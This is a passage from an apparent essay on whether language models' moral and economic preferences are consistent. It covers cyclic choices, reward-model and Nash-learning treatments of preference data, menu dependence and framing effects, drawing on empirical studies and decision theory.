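| | A worse than B | B worse than C | C worse than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Swapped order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The likelier answers form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A in the original order, and the opposite cycle in the swapped order. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, although the model never gave answers that fit this ranking.

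Mazeika and colleagues also averaged answers across the two orders in which the options were presented before counting cycles, which may have removed some. However, GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated or reworded the questions. Even so, a user sees only one answer to one version of a question, and the average may not match the answer given in any actual conversation.

An earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), also found limited consistency. It put five moral questions to 39 models from 2024, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, the models had to choose from a restricted list of combined answers without explaining their choice. On an index related to Afriat's test, only seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers, a level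 about two would reach by chance.

A model can also rank options consistently and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six recent models a description of someone's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for an option. Others asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the price of the better flight should have to rise by $100 to make the two equally good.

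For five of the models, no single set of dollar values could fit the answers in any of nine groups of questions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The best-fitting values missed the average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Transitivity alone wouldn't correct errors of magnitude, which matter whenever a model has to judge how many small harms outweigh a large one.

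### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three raters rank three candidates for one donor kidney: the youngest patient, the sickest, and the one who has waited longest.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Youngest | Sickest | Longest waiting |
| 2 | Sickest | Longest waiting | Youngest |
| 3 | Longest waiting | Youngest | Sickest |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer the youngest to the sickest. Raters 1 and 2 prefer the sickest to the one who has waited longest. Raters 2 and 3 prefer the one who has waited longest to the youngest. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the three two-to-one majorities form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed it in 1785. Ramon Llull had noticed the problem in church elections five centuries earlier.

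The raters give different weight to youth, need and waiting time, and majority voting combines their individual rankings into a cycle. The cycle therefore doesn't show that any of them made a mistake.

With three raters and three options, random rankings produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6 per cent. Cycles become more likely as options are added. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses being ranked grows. The proof holds even when some rankings are more common than others, as long as every ranking has some chance of appearing.

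However, one cycle among thousands of responses may not matter much, and real raters often agree about which responses are poor. The human comparisons in the REPAIR experiment, for example, contained few cycles. Majority cycles matter more for questions like the kidney case, where reasonable people rank several principles differently.

Some methods train models on votes of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's political preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. For each pair of outcomes, the training target was the share of simulated citizens who chose each. These shares can contain a majority cycle, so a model could learn its targets perfectly and become less transitive.

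### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues argue that something like the kidney vote happens inside language models. A model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters, so its answers might resemble the votes of a parliament more than the judgments of one person. Ajayi and colleagues found a hint of this in their results by topic. With reasoning on, models passed their test 89 per cent of the time for statements about life and species, but only 39 per cent for personal freedom, on which people disagree more. The difference may not be reliable, because these topics had only four and three series respectively.

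Before fitting several rankings, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one would do. They considered models in which each item has one score and every comparison adds independent random errors of the same kind. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability of choosing i over j. If i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, any such model implies

pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ)

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers measured how far each language model's answers fell short of it on average, then simulated how large a shortfall chance alone would produce. The measured shortfalls were usually larger. They remained significant when the wording and presentation order were held fixed, so changes in the prompt could not explain all of them.

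The condition is demanding, and a model can violate it without forming a cycle. Suppose a model chooses i over j 92 per cent of the time, j over k 58 per cent and i over k 65 per cent. The last figure violates the condition because it is far below 92, but the ranking i, j, k still agrees with every majority. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used can produce these numbers if the utility of k varies much more than those of i and j, but it cannot produce a majority cycle like the one that gpt-oss-20b formed among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

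Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here k labels a ranking, and πₖ is the share of answers that come from it. Within ranking k, αₖ is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability.

The researchers tested the mixture by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and using it to predict the hidden answers. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It helped most with the Moral Machine and a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes.

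People's answers to the Moral Machine also fitted a mixture of rankings. The most common, which accounted for 59 per cent of the human comparisons, spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Another, at 26 per cent, spared doctors and executives and sacrificed children and pregnant women. A third accounted for the remaining 15 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings, neither of which matched either of the two most common human rankings.

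DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have almost five rankings on the same dilemmas, but this number is doubtful because the formula allowed at most five, and in trials on artificial data the method became less reliable when the true number was five.

A model can also have several rankings without having several moral outlooks. OLMo 3 7B seemed to have about five rankings of cities by population but only about two and a half rankings of the people in the Moral Machine. Its extra rankings of cities must reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues accept this explanation for factual tasks and interpret the moral results as evidence of plural values, but they haven't confirmed that interpretation in other ways, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning changes with the ranking.

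The results of Wasson and colleagues suggest the opposite, since only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Fewer sets fitted a mixture than a single ranking because the mixture test restricts the exact probabilities. Suppose a model always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time. Its majority choices are consistent with the ranking x, y, z. But no mixture can explain how often it makes each choice, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, so the model would choose x over z every time.

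The two studies used different models and moral questions, and combined answers differently. Chawla and colleagues pooled answers from four wordings and two presentation orders before fitting their mixture. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, and when they averaged across orders, four of their five models also fitted a mixture. Some of the apparent rankings may therefore reflect wording or position rather than competing values.

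### What a single score leaves out

A reward model's scores put all responses in a single order, so they cannot represent a cycle. The Bradley–Terry formula also restricts the strength of preferences. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the odds are 7 to 3 each time. The formula multiplies these odds, so it gives A odds of 49 to 9 over C, or 84 per cent, regardless of how many raters actually prefer A to C.

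Even when the votes contain a cycle, training produces scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, ranks responses by their Borda scores. In the simplest case, a response's Borda score is its average share of the vote against the others.

Suppose 100 raters consider the kidney case:

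| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Youngest | Sickest | Longest waiting |
| 40 | Sickest | Longest waiting | Youngest |
| 30 | Longest waiting | Youngest | Sickest |
| 10 | Youngest | Longest waiting | Sickest |

The youngest beats the sickest by 60 to 40, the sickest beats the longest waiting by 60 to 40, and the longest waiting beats the youngest by 70 to 30. The average shares are 55 per cent for the longest waiting, 50 for the sickest and 45 for the youngest, and the reward model ranks them in that order. That ranking reverses two of the three majority judgments, although reversing one would have removed the cycle.

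A single score can go against a clear majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A gets the higher score. The developer then adds a slightly clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins an average of 60 per cent of the votes in its comparisons, but B now wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against the clumsier version, an average of 70. The reward model therefore puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily generate near-copies like this.

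Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. A response's score then depends on how many pairs it wins, which puts A first again. The same votes can therefore produce either result, depending on a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

Further training magnifies small differences in score. At its optimum, the standard method multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, a β of 10 makes the higher-scoring one about seven times as likely as the other.

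### Training toward an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without the single score. The developer trains a model to predict how likely raters are to prefer one response to another, and these predictions can contain cycles. The language model then plays a game in which it tries to give responses that raters prefer to an opponent's. Write π for the way a model distributes its responses. The goal is the π that does best against its strongest opponent:

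π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

In practice, the model usually plays against versions of itself.

For the 100 kidney raters, the solution recommends the sickest patient half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. No opponent can average more than half the vote against this mixture. For example, an opponent that always recommends the patient who has waited longest wins 40 per cent of the vote when the solution recommends the sickest patient, 70 per cent when it recommends the youngest and 50 per cent when both make the same recommendation. Weighted by how often the solution makes each recommendation, the average is 50 per cent.

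Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, the solution to Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no single response beats every other by a majority. Under their assumptions, such a response becomes less likely to exist as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences that a reward model would tend to erase.

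This protection requires a cycle. In the example with the clumsy copy, A beats both other responses by 60 to 40, so the equilibrium gives A every time and the other 40 raters never get their preferred answer. Here the reward model, unlike Nash learning, favours the minority. Real systems also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which preserves some variety under either method.

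Halpern and colleagues give another argument for the equilibrium. Votes show which response a rater prefers but not how strongly, so any method that relies on them can choose a response that leaves raters worse off on average than another would. Under certain assumptions about how raters choose, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning. When raters choose very decisively, the worst case for a standard reward model is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning.

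But a random mixture is a strange way to give moral advice. Two hospitals could ask the same question and receive different recommendations, neither of which would show that people disagree. A lottery among the three patients might be fair, but a hospital should be able to decide openly to hold one.

### Adding a cyclic part to the score

Another approach keeps the score and adds a term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the preference for response i over response j as

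s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ

and use the logistic function to turn s into a probability. The r terms are ordinary scores. Each v is a list of numbers that describes a response, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping i and j reverses the sign of the last term.

In the simplest version, each v is a point on a circle, and the last term is the sine of the angle from i to j. If three responses have equal scores and lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of about 70 per cent, because the sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87. A fourth response with a score 3 points higher beats each of them at least 88 per cent of the time, because the sine can subtract at most 1. A model with only the circular term could not represent such a response, since no point on the circle is ahead of all three.

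Huang and colleagues tested their model on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must usually pick the best of four responses. Built on Gemma 2B, their model scored 57.6 per cent, against 55.9 for an ordinary reward model and 56.4 for the best purely cyclic one. Built on Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 71.0, against 70.1 for each of the other two. These gains are small, and the benchmark's acceptable answers are fixed in advance, so a better score doesn't show that the model has captured real cycles in human preferences. In separate trials on artificial votes that contained a cycle and one dominant response, the model learned both patterns.

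The researchers also used their model to train Gemma 2 9B through self-play. Training began with the ordinary scores alone and gradually added the cyclic part. On a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model, Gemma's win rate rose from 38.4 to a peak of 52.2 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for self-play with an ordinary reward model. The method seems practical, but these tests don't measure whether the trained model still expresses minority views on contested questions.

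### What one ordering does to a minority view

If a model answered the Moral Machine's questions in the same proportions as people do, about a quarter of its answers would come from the ranking that spares doctors and executives before children. Training it to follow a single ranking would probably move it toward the most common one, and the less common views would disappear. The model might then resemble Gemma 4 31B, although nobody has shown that consistency training gave Gemma its single ranking.

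Transitivity gives no reason to remove a minority's ranking that values executives above children, because that ranking is as transitive as the majority's. Many people would be glad if training removed it, but the same training would also remove a minority's objection to sacrificing criminals first. A developer who wants to drop one view and keep the other needs a moral reason.

Developers can instead enforce transitivity within each view. They could ask a model to answer one batch of kidney cases as someone who puts medical need first and another as someone who puts waiting time first, and penalize only cycles within a batch. Andrews's proposal to keep a model in one role throughout a batch would fit this well. Such training would still correct an adviser who puts need first but sometimes forgets which patient is sicker, without forcing the two views into one ranking.

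Someone would still have to decide which views deserve their own batch, and how the model should answer a user who hasn't chosen a view. In the kidney case, it could explain that the recommendation depends on whether youth, need or waiting time matters most, and identify which patient each principle favours.

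## Choices that depend on the menu, and how options are described

Any check for cycles assumes that an option stays the same from one question to the next. When gpt-oss-20b compared the old woman with the executive and then with the young athlete, the test counted sparing her as the same option both times. But sparing her instead of the athlete may not be the same option as sparing her instead of the executive. If we count these as two options, the cycle disappears. Splitting options this way can remove any cycle, so someone has to decide when to allow it.

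### Adding a third option

Suppose an agent chooses A when only A and B are available. If a third option C is added, the agent may switch to C but should not switch to B. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A preference that violates it is menu-dependent, because it changes with the other options available.

A well-known joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows the appeal of the condition. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say there is also cherry, he changes his order to blueberry.

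Two other conditions have similar names. The independence axiom for gambles concerns a third prize that the agent might win whichever gamble they pick, whereas an agent choosing from a menu gets C only by picking it. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires that a group's ranking of A and B depend only on how its members rank A and B. Borda scores violate Arrow's condition. They also depend on the menu, so adding a clumsy copy of B could move B ahead of A in the earlier example.

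### The last apple and the invitation to tea

The economist Amartya Sen thought that sensible people often violate menu independence. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss two of his cases in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. In one, which resembles the story of Erna, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding the second apple therefore changes the guest's choice from nothing to the first apple.

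In the other case, someone would rather accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay at home. When the acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person decides to stay at home. They never wanted the cocaine, but they learned something about the host from the offer. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had made a similar point in 1957 about a diner who chooses salmon over steak, but chooses steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. The diner may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak.

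Like Morgenbesser, this diner picks A from A and B, then B from A, B and C. Only one of them has a good reason, but records of their choices would look the same. This seems enough to establish Sen's point.

The tea case is the easier one to reconcile with stable preferences, because the menu changes the guest's beliefs but not the value of each outcome. Suppose tea in a house without cocaine is worth 10 to the guest, staying at home 5, and tea in a house with cocaine 0. The guest should go if the chance of a house without cocaine is above one half. The host's offer of cocaine reduces that chance to zero, so the guest stays at home.

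The apple case is different because the menu changes whether taking the apple is rude, not what the guest knows about the apple. Bossert and Suzumura handle this by listing the options that a norm forbids on each menu, then requiring the person's choice to be at least as good as every permitted option. If the norm forbids only taking the last apple, both of the guest's choices meet this requirement. A guest who took an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three would still violate it.

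Their method works with any list of forbidden options, though they don't suggest that every list is a good one. If the list forbade everything except what the person chose, any behaviour would pass the test. The test is therefore informative only if someone can say which norms are worth following, and the choices themselves don't show that.

### The all or nothing problem

The philosopher Joe Horton described a moral case of menu dependence in 2017. As Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, presents it, two children face a deadly threat, and you have three options:

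- Do nothing.
- Save one child by sacrificing your arms.
- Save both children by sacrificing your arms.

It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Yet if you could not save both, saving one would be permissible and even heroic. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018), quotes an earlier case of this kind by Derek Parfit, in which someone can save one or both of a stranger's arms, with the same great sacrifice either way.

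In a talk on Horton's case, Gordon-Solmon (2020) explained this pattern by pointing out that keeping her arms is the only interest the rescuer can cite to excuse herself. That interest can excuse her for saving no one, but not for leaving a child behind once she has given up her arms.

Horton noticed that if doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than save only one. That would discourage someone who is willing to save one child, but not both, from saving anyone. Horton's solution is that if you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you can no longer cite the sacrifice as an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you still won't save both, you ought to save one.

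Pummer finds two difficulties with this solution. It implies that nobody who makes such a sacrifice goes beyond their duty, since their willingness made it a duty. It also requires less of people who are unwilling to help than of people who are willing.

Pummer instead denies that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, someone who won't do the best thing ought to choose the permissible one. Suppose you can die in agony to save a hundred children, or die in the same agony to save the hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Saving only the hundred is wrong, because you let the other child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that they ought to let the hundred die, even though letting them die is permissible. Pummer concludes that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best.

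On this view, an act can be wrong and still be better than a permissible one. Saving both children is better than saving one, and saving one is better than saving none, whatever the other options are, but which acts are permissible depends on the options. A developer could therefore expect a model to rank saving one child above saving none whether or not it could save both, but should not expect its judgments of which acts are wrong to stay the same.

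If a developer penalized the change in permissibility anyway, the model could avoid the penalty by giving one of three answers: that saving only one child is fine even when saving both requires no greater sacrifice, that everyone must sacrifice their arms when doing so would save two children, or that saving one child is wrong even when only one can be saved. Each answer satisfies menu independence but seems worse than the original judgments.

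### Maurice the reluctant mountaineer

The standard defense of the axioms against such cases is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Taking the last apple then counts as a different outcome from taking one of two apples, so the guest can consistently prefer taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. Defenders of the independence axiom for gambles use the same strategy.

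John Broome's example of Maurice shows how this works for a cycle. In the version that Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives, Maurice prefers staying at home (H) to visiting Rome (R), because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering (M), because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, so cowardice doesn't come into that comparison. His preferences form a cycle:

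H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

Now divide staying at home into two outcomes. Let Hᵣ be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hₘ staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Only Hₘ is cowardly, so Maurice's preferences become

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ

The cycle has gone, and Maurice hasn't changed any of his choices.

Transitivity now requires him to prefer Hᵣ to M. He can never face that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is available means turning it down. The philosopher James Dreier argued that we can still ask Maurice to imagine the choice, and whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather go mountaineering, redescription has not removed the cycle, and his preferences are irrational. So on Dreier's view, transitivity still constrains Maurice, though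 partly through choices he could never make.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this test may use the wrong pair of options. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing. She loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. In her case Rome needs two descriptions, and she has no reason to prefer Hᵣ to M. Dreier could reply by testing every such comparison, but Mamou thinks that is unreasonable to ask of a person. It is less of a burden for a language model, which can answer thousands of hypothetical questions.

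### When redescription goes too far

A more serious problem is that almost anyone can use Maurice's defence. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat "Fiat offered beside Renault" and "Fiat offered beside Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's cycle disappears too. He can even pass Dreier's test by saying that he would prefer "Fiat offered beside Renault" to Volkswagen.

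Any cycle can be redescribed in the same way. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If we let any difference make two options distinct, no pattern of choices between pairs violates transitivity. But if we never let differences that depend on the alternatives do this, Maurice counts as irrational under transitivity along with Herb, and the polite guest counts as irrational under menu independence.

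Money-pump arguments can't settle how finely to describe outcomes. Suppose Maurice pays to move from home to the mountains, then to Rome, and then back home. He has lost money for nothing only if being home at the end is the same outcome as being home at the start, which is what is in dispute. Filipović notes that the argument works only if we assume that outcomes should be described as goods people can trade.

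Broome's answer is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his second version, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between those that differ only in ways that don't matter. Either version can distinguish Maurice's case from Herb's. If refusing to go mountaineering really is cowardly, that is a reason to think worse of staying at home. But Volkswagen's presence on the list doesn't change what Fiat shares will earn, so Herb's preferences still form a cycle.

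Broome's principle implies that some single preferences are irrational, such as Herb's preference for Fiat beside Renault over Fiat beside Volkswagen. This conflicts with a view held by many decision theorists and inspired by David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and rationality forbids only certain combinations. Broome accepts the implication and uses it as an argument against the Humean view.

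Filipović objects that the principle is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't, and we need a list of the feelings that a rational person may take into account. If it isn't a good enough reason, it is unclear why Maurice should care about the principle, since the feeling plainly matters to him. We can't settle this by asking whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, because that depends on whether Maurice is right to care about it.

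Mamou tries to save the Humean view by separating two tasks. Decision theory starts from descriptions of outcomes that already include everything that matters to the agent, and a separate theory has to set the standard for an acceptable description. This would stop people from inventing differences after the fact, but it doesn't help with Herb, who sincerely cares which shares are offered together. Filipović would rather keep the simple descriptions and accept that transitivity applies only in some domains. For example, it could apply to investments made for profit but not to holidays that test one's courage. But choosing the domains also requires a judgment about when comparisons should matter.

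The objection to Broome is therefore correct, but it also applies to his rivals. Any test that counts Herb as irrational but not Maurice must include a view about what is worth caring about.

### Who writes the descriptions

A program that checks a model's answers for consistency needs a rule for deciding when two answers concern the same option. Most tests give each option one label and use it in every question, which assumes that the other options available never affect what an option is worth.

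The old woman, the executive and the athlete make the consequences clear. With one label for each person, the judgments form a cycle. With separate labels for sparing the old woman at the executive's expense and at the athlete's, they form a ranking:

1. Spare the old woman instead of the executive.
2. Spare the executive.
3. Spare the athlete.
4. Spare the old woman instead of the athlete.

The answers are the same in both cases, but coherence training would try to change them only under the first set of labels. Someone might defend the second set by saying it is unfair for an old person to survive at a much younger person's expense. Whether to accept that defence is a moral question about age, and whoever writes the labels answers it before the program computes any penalty.

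Developers can make this decision more openly by writing down which features of a menu may change a judgment, and why, before they collect any answers. Bossert and Suzumura's lists of forbidden options are one way to do this. The model would then have to apply the same exceptions everywhere, and couldn't avoid a penalty by inventing a new one for each case. Other people could also object to an exception, which is difficult when it is hidden in the labels.

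### Menu dependence in language models

Some menu dependence in current models is hard to defend under any reasonable description. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. They added a third investment with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one original investment over the other.

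Their index for a single comparison is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds change, in either direction. A score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.503. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 by a factor of about 1.2.

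Even a large change in the odds often makes little difference to the choice. If a model chose one investment 99.9 per cent of the time, cutting the odds by a factor of 15 would reduce this to 98.5 per cent. But if it started at 94 per cent, the same change would reduce it to about 50 per cent. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that the models' rankings were fairly stable while the strength of their preferences was not. The same models scored at least 0.857 out of 1 for transitivity, so a test that used only pairs would have missed most of the problem.

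The bad investment seems to give no information about the other two, and no norm of politeness or fairness applies, so these changes look like errors. Models with a strong bias towards one position on the list also tended to do worse, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the layout of the question. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first.

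Training against this kind of menu dependence seems safe, at least for investments, because adding a bad one gives nobody a reason to reconsider the first two. The same penalty would be risky on moral questions, where a third option, such as the chance to save both children, can change how the others should be judged.

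## Symmetry between orders, wordings and persons

Changing the order or wording of the options does not change what a model can choose, whereas adding a bad investment does. Some tests of symmetry also swap the people involved. The case for ignoring these changes is strongest for order and weaker for wording. When people are swapped, it depends on how they are related to one another.

### Order

Who should get a donor kidney doesn't depend on which patient the question mentions first. The order of a list can carry information if someone chose it. For example, a doctor who mentions surgery before medication may be recommending surgery. The order can also reflect a fact, such as who has waited longest. If a program shuffles the options at random, their order carries neither kind of information, and the developer can tell the model that the options were shuffled.

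In the remaining case, a tie, someone who finds two options equally good may take the first, and will then seem to change their mind when the options trade places. This habit is harmless when choosing between two brands of soap, but it would be unfair to a patient who always comes second in an alphabetical list. A test can avoid the problem by accepting "equally good" as an answer.

Wasson and colleagues found that order changed models' rankings of moral principles, but many tests of order also confuse position with labels. In 2024 Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, separated the two by presenting each moral question in four versions. For a question about whether to help with a suicide, they were:

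| Version | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Refuse | B. Help |
| Text swapped | A. Help | B. Refuse |
| Labels swapped | B. Refuse | A. Help |
| Whole lines swapped | B. Help | A. Refuse |

A model that always picks the first line looks consistent if the tester swaps only the labels, because it chooses the same answer both times. A model that always picks B looks consistent if the tester swaps only whole lines, moving each label with its answer. Llama-2-13b tended to pick B whichever answer it labeled, and on hard questions its consistency scores for these two swaps differed by almost 80 points.

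After adjusting for both habits, Zhou and colleagues found that 12 models were consistent 84.8 per cent of the time on questions with a clear answer, but only 60.7 per cent on questions without one. Random answers would be consistent about 50 per cent of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

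### The disease problem

A framing effect is a change of judgment caused by describing the same options in different words. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between two programmes described by the number of lives saved, and a group of 155 read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths.

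| Description | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%) |

Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They compare it to a change of viewpoint, which can make the lower of two mountains look taller without giving anyone a reason to believe it is. An official who reasoned this way would in effect let whoever wrote the briefing choose the programme.

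Framing can also cost people money. Another 150 students made two choices side by side. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and most took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, those choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Seventy-three per cent chose the worse pair and 3 per cent the better one. When another 86 people saw the pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one, so the original choices look like a mistake rather than a considered exception.

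### When a description carries information

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different evidence, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Suppose half of all treatments are unusually dangerous, and doctors quote the death rate for 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the others, and otherwise quote the survival rate. A patient who hears a death rate should raise the probability that the treatment is unusually dangerous from 50 to 67 per cent, and one who hears a survival rate should lower it to 36 per cent. Even a patient who knows that 20 per cent of people die can take the doctor's wording as evidence that this is high for such treatments.

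Their experiments show that speakers choose words in this way. Participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent reported the number of blacks if the die had one black side, but only 36 per cent did if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than the die would lead them to expect. Listeners seem to notice this too. Participants were more likely to hand over a cup that had started full when an experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup".

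Sher and McKenzie therefore replace the usual rule with a weaker one: descriptions should lead to the same decision if they carry the same information, including what the speaker's choice of words reveals. This rule handles simple cases well, such as beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat", but the disease problem is harder. In one of their experiments, people read complete descriptions of both programmes, chose one, and then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. 81 per cent of those who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. The wording can therefore hint at a recommendation. But most participants described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much of the effect such hints explain.

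The defence also requires a cooperative speaker. In an experiment by Leong (2018), speakers competing with their listeners stopped choosing words in the usual way, and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from the wording. A patient should likewise give little weight to a salesman's choice to quote survival rates rather than death rates.

When a program writes both versions of a test question, the choice of wording carries no information, but the model may not have been told this. Penalizing it for responding to the wording could train it to ignore hints that matter in real conversations. A fairer test would include a statement that the description was picked at random, or give both halves of each outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die".

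### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when the new description adds no information. His main example, in *Frame It Again* (2020) and a later exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, is Agamemnon. The goddess Artemis demands that Agamemnon kill his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail for Troy. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

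Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational. Each description draws attention to values that the other leaves out, and someone who considered only one description would understand the decision less well.

Critics reply that Agamemnon has conflicting reasons, not conflicting preferences. The goddess's command is a reason for the sacrifice, and Iphigenia's being his daughter is a reason against it. He may not yet have an overall preference, or there may be none to have. Another reply is that his preferences hold only other things being equal. He would rather obey than fail his people if nothing else were at stake, but here obeying means killing his daughter. One could also treat the act under each description as a separate option, but that would also excuse the framing effect in the disease problem, just as splitting outcomes excused Herb's choice of shares.

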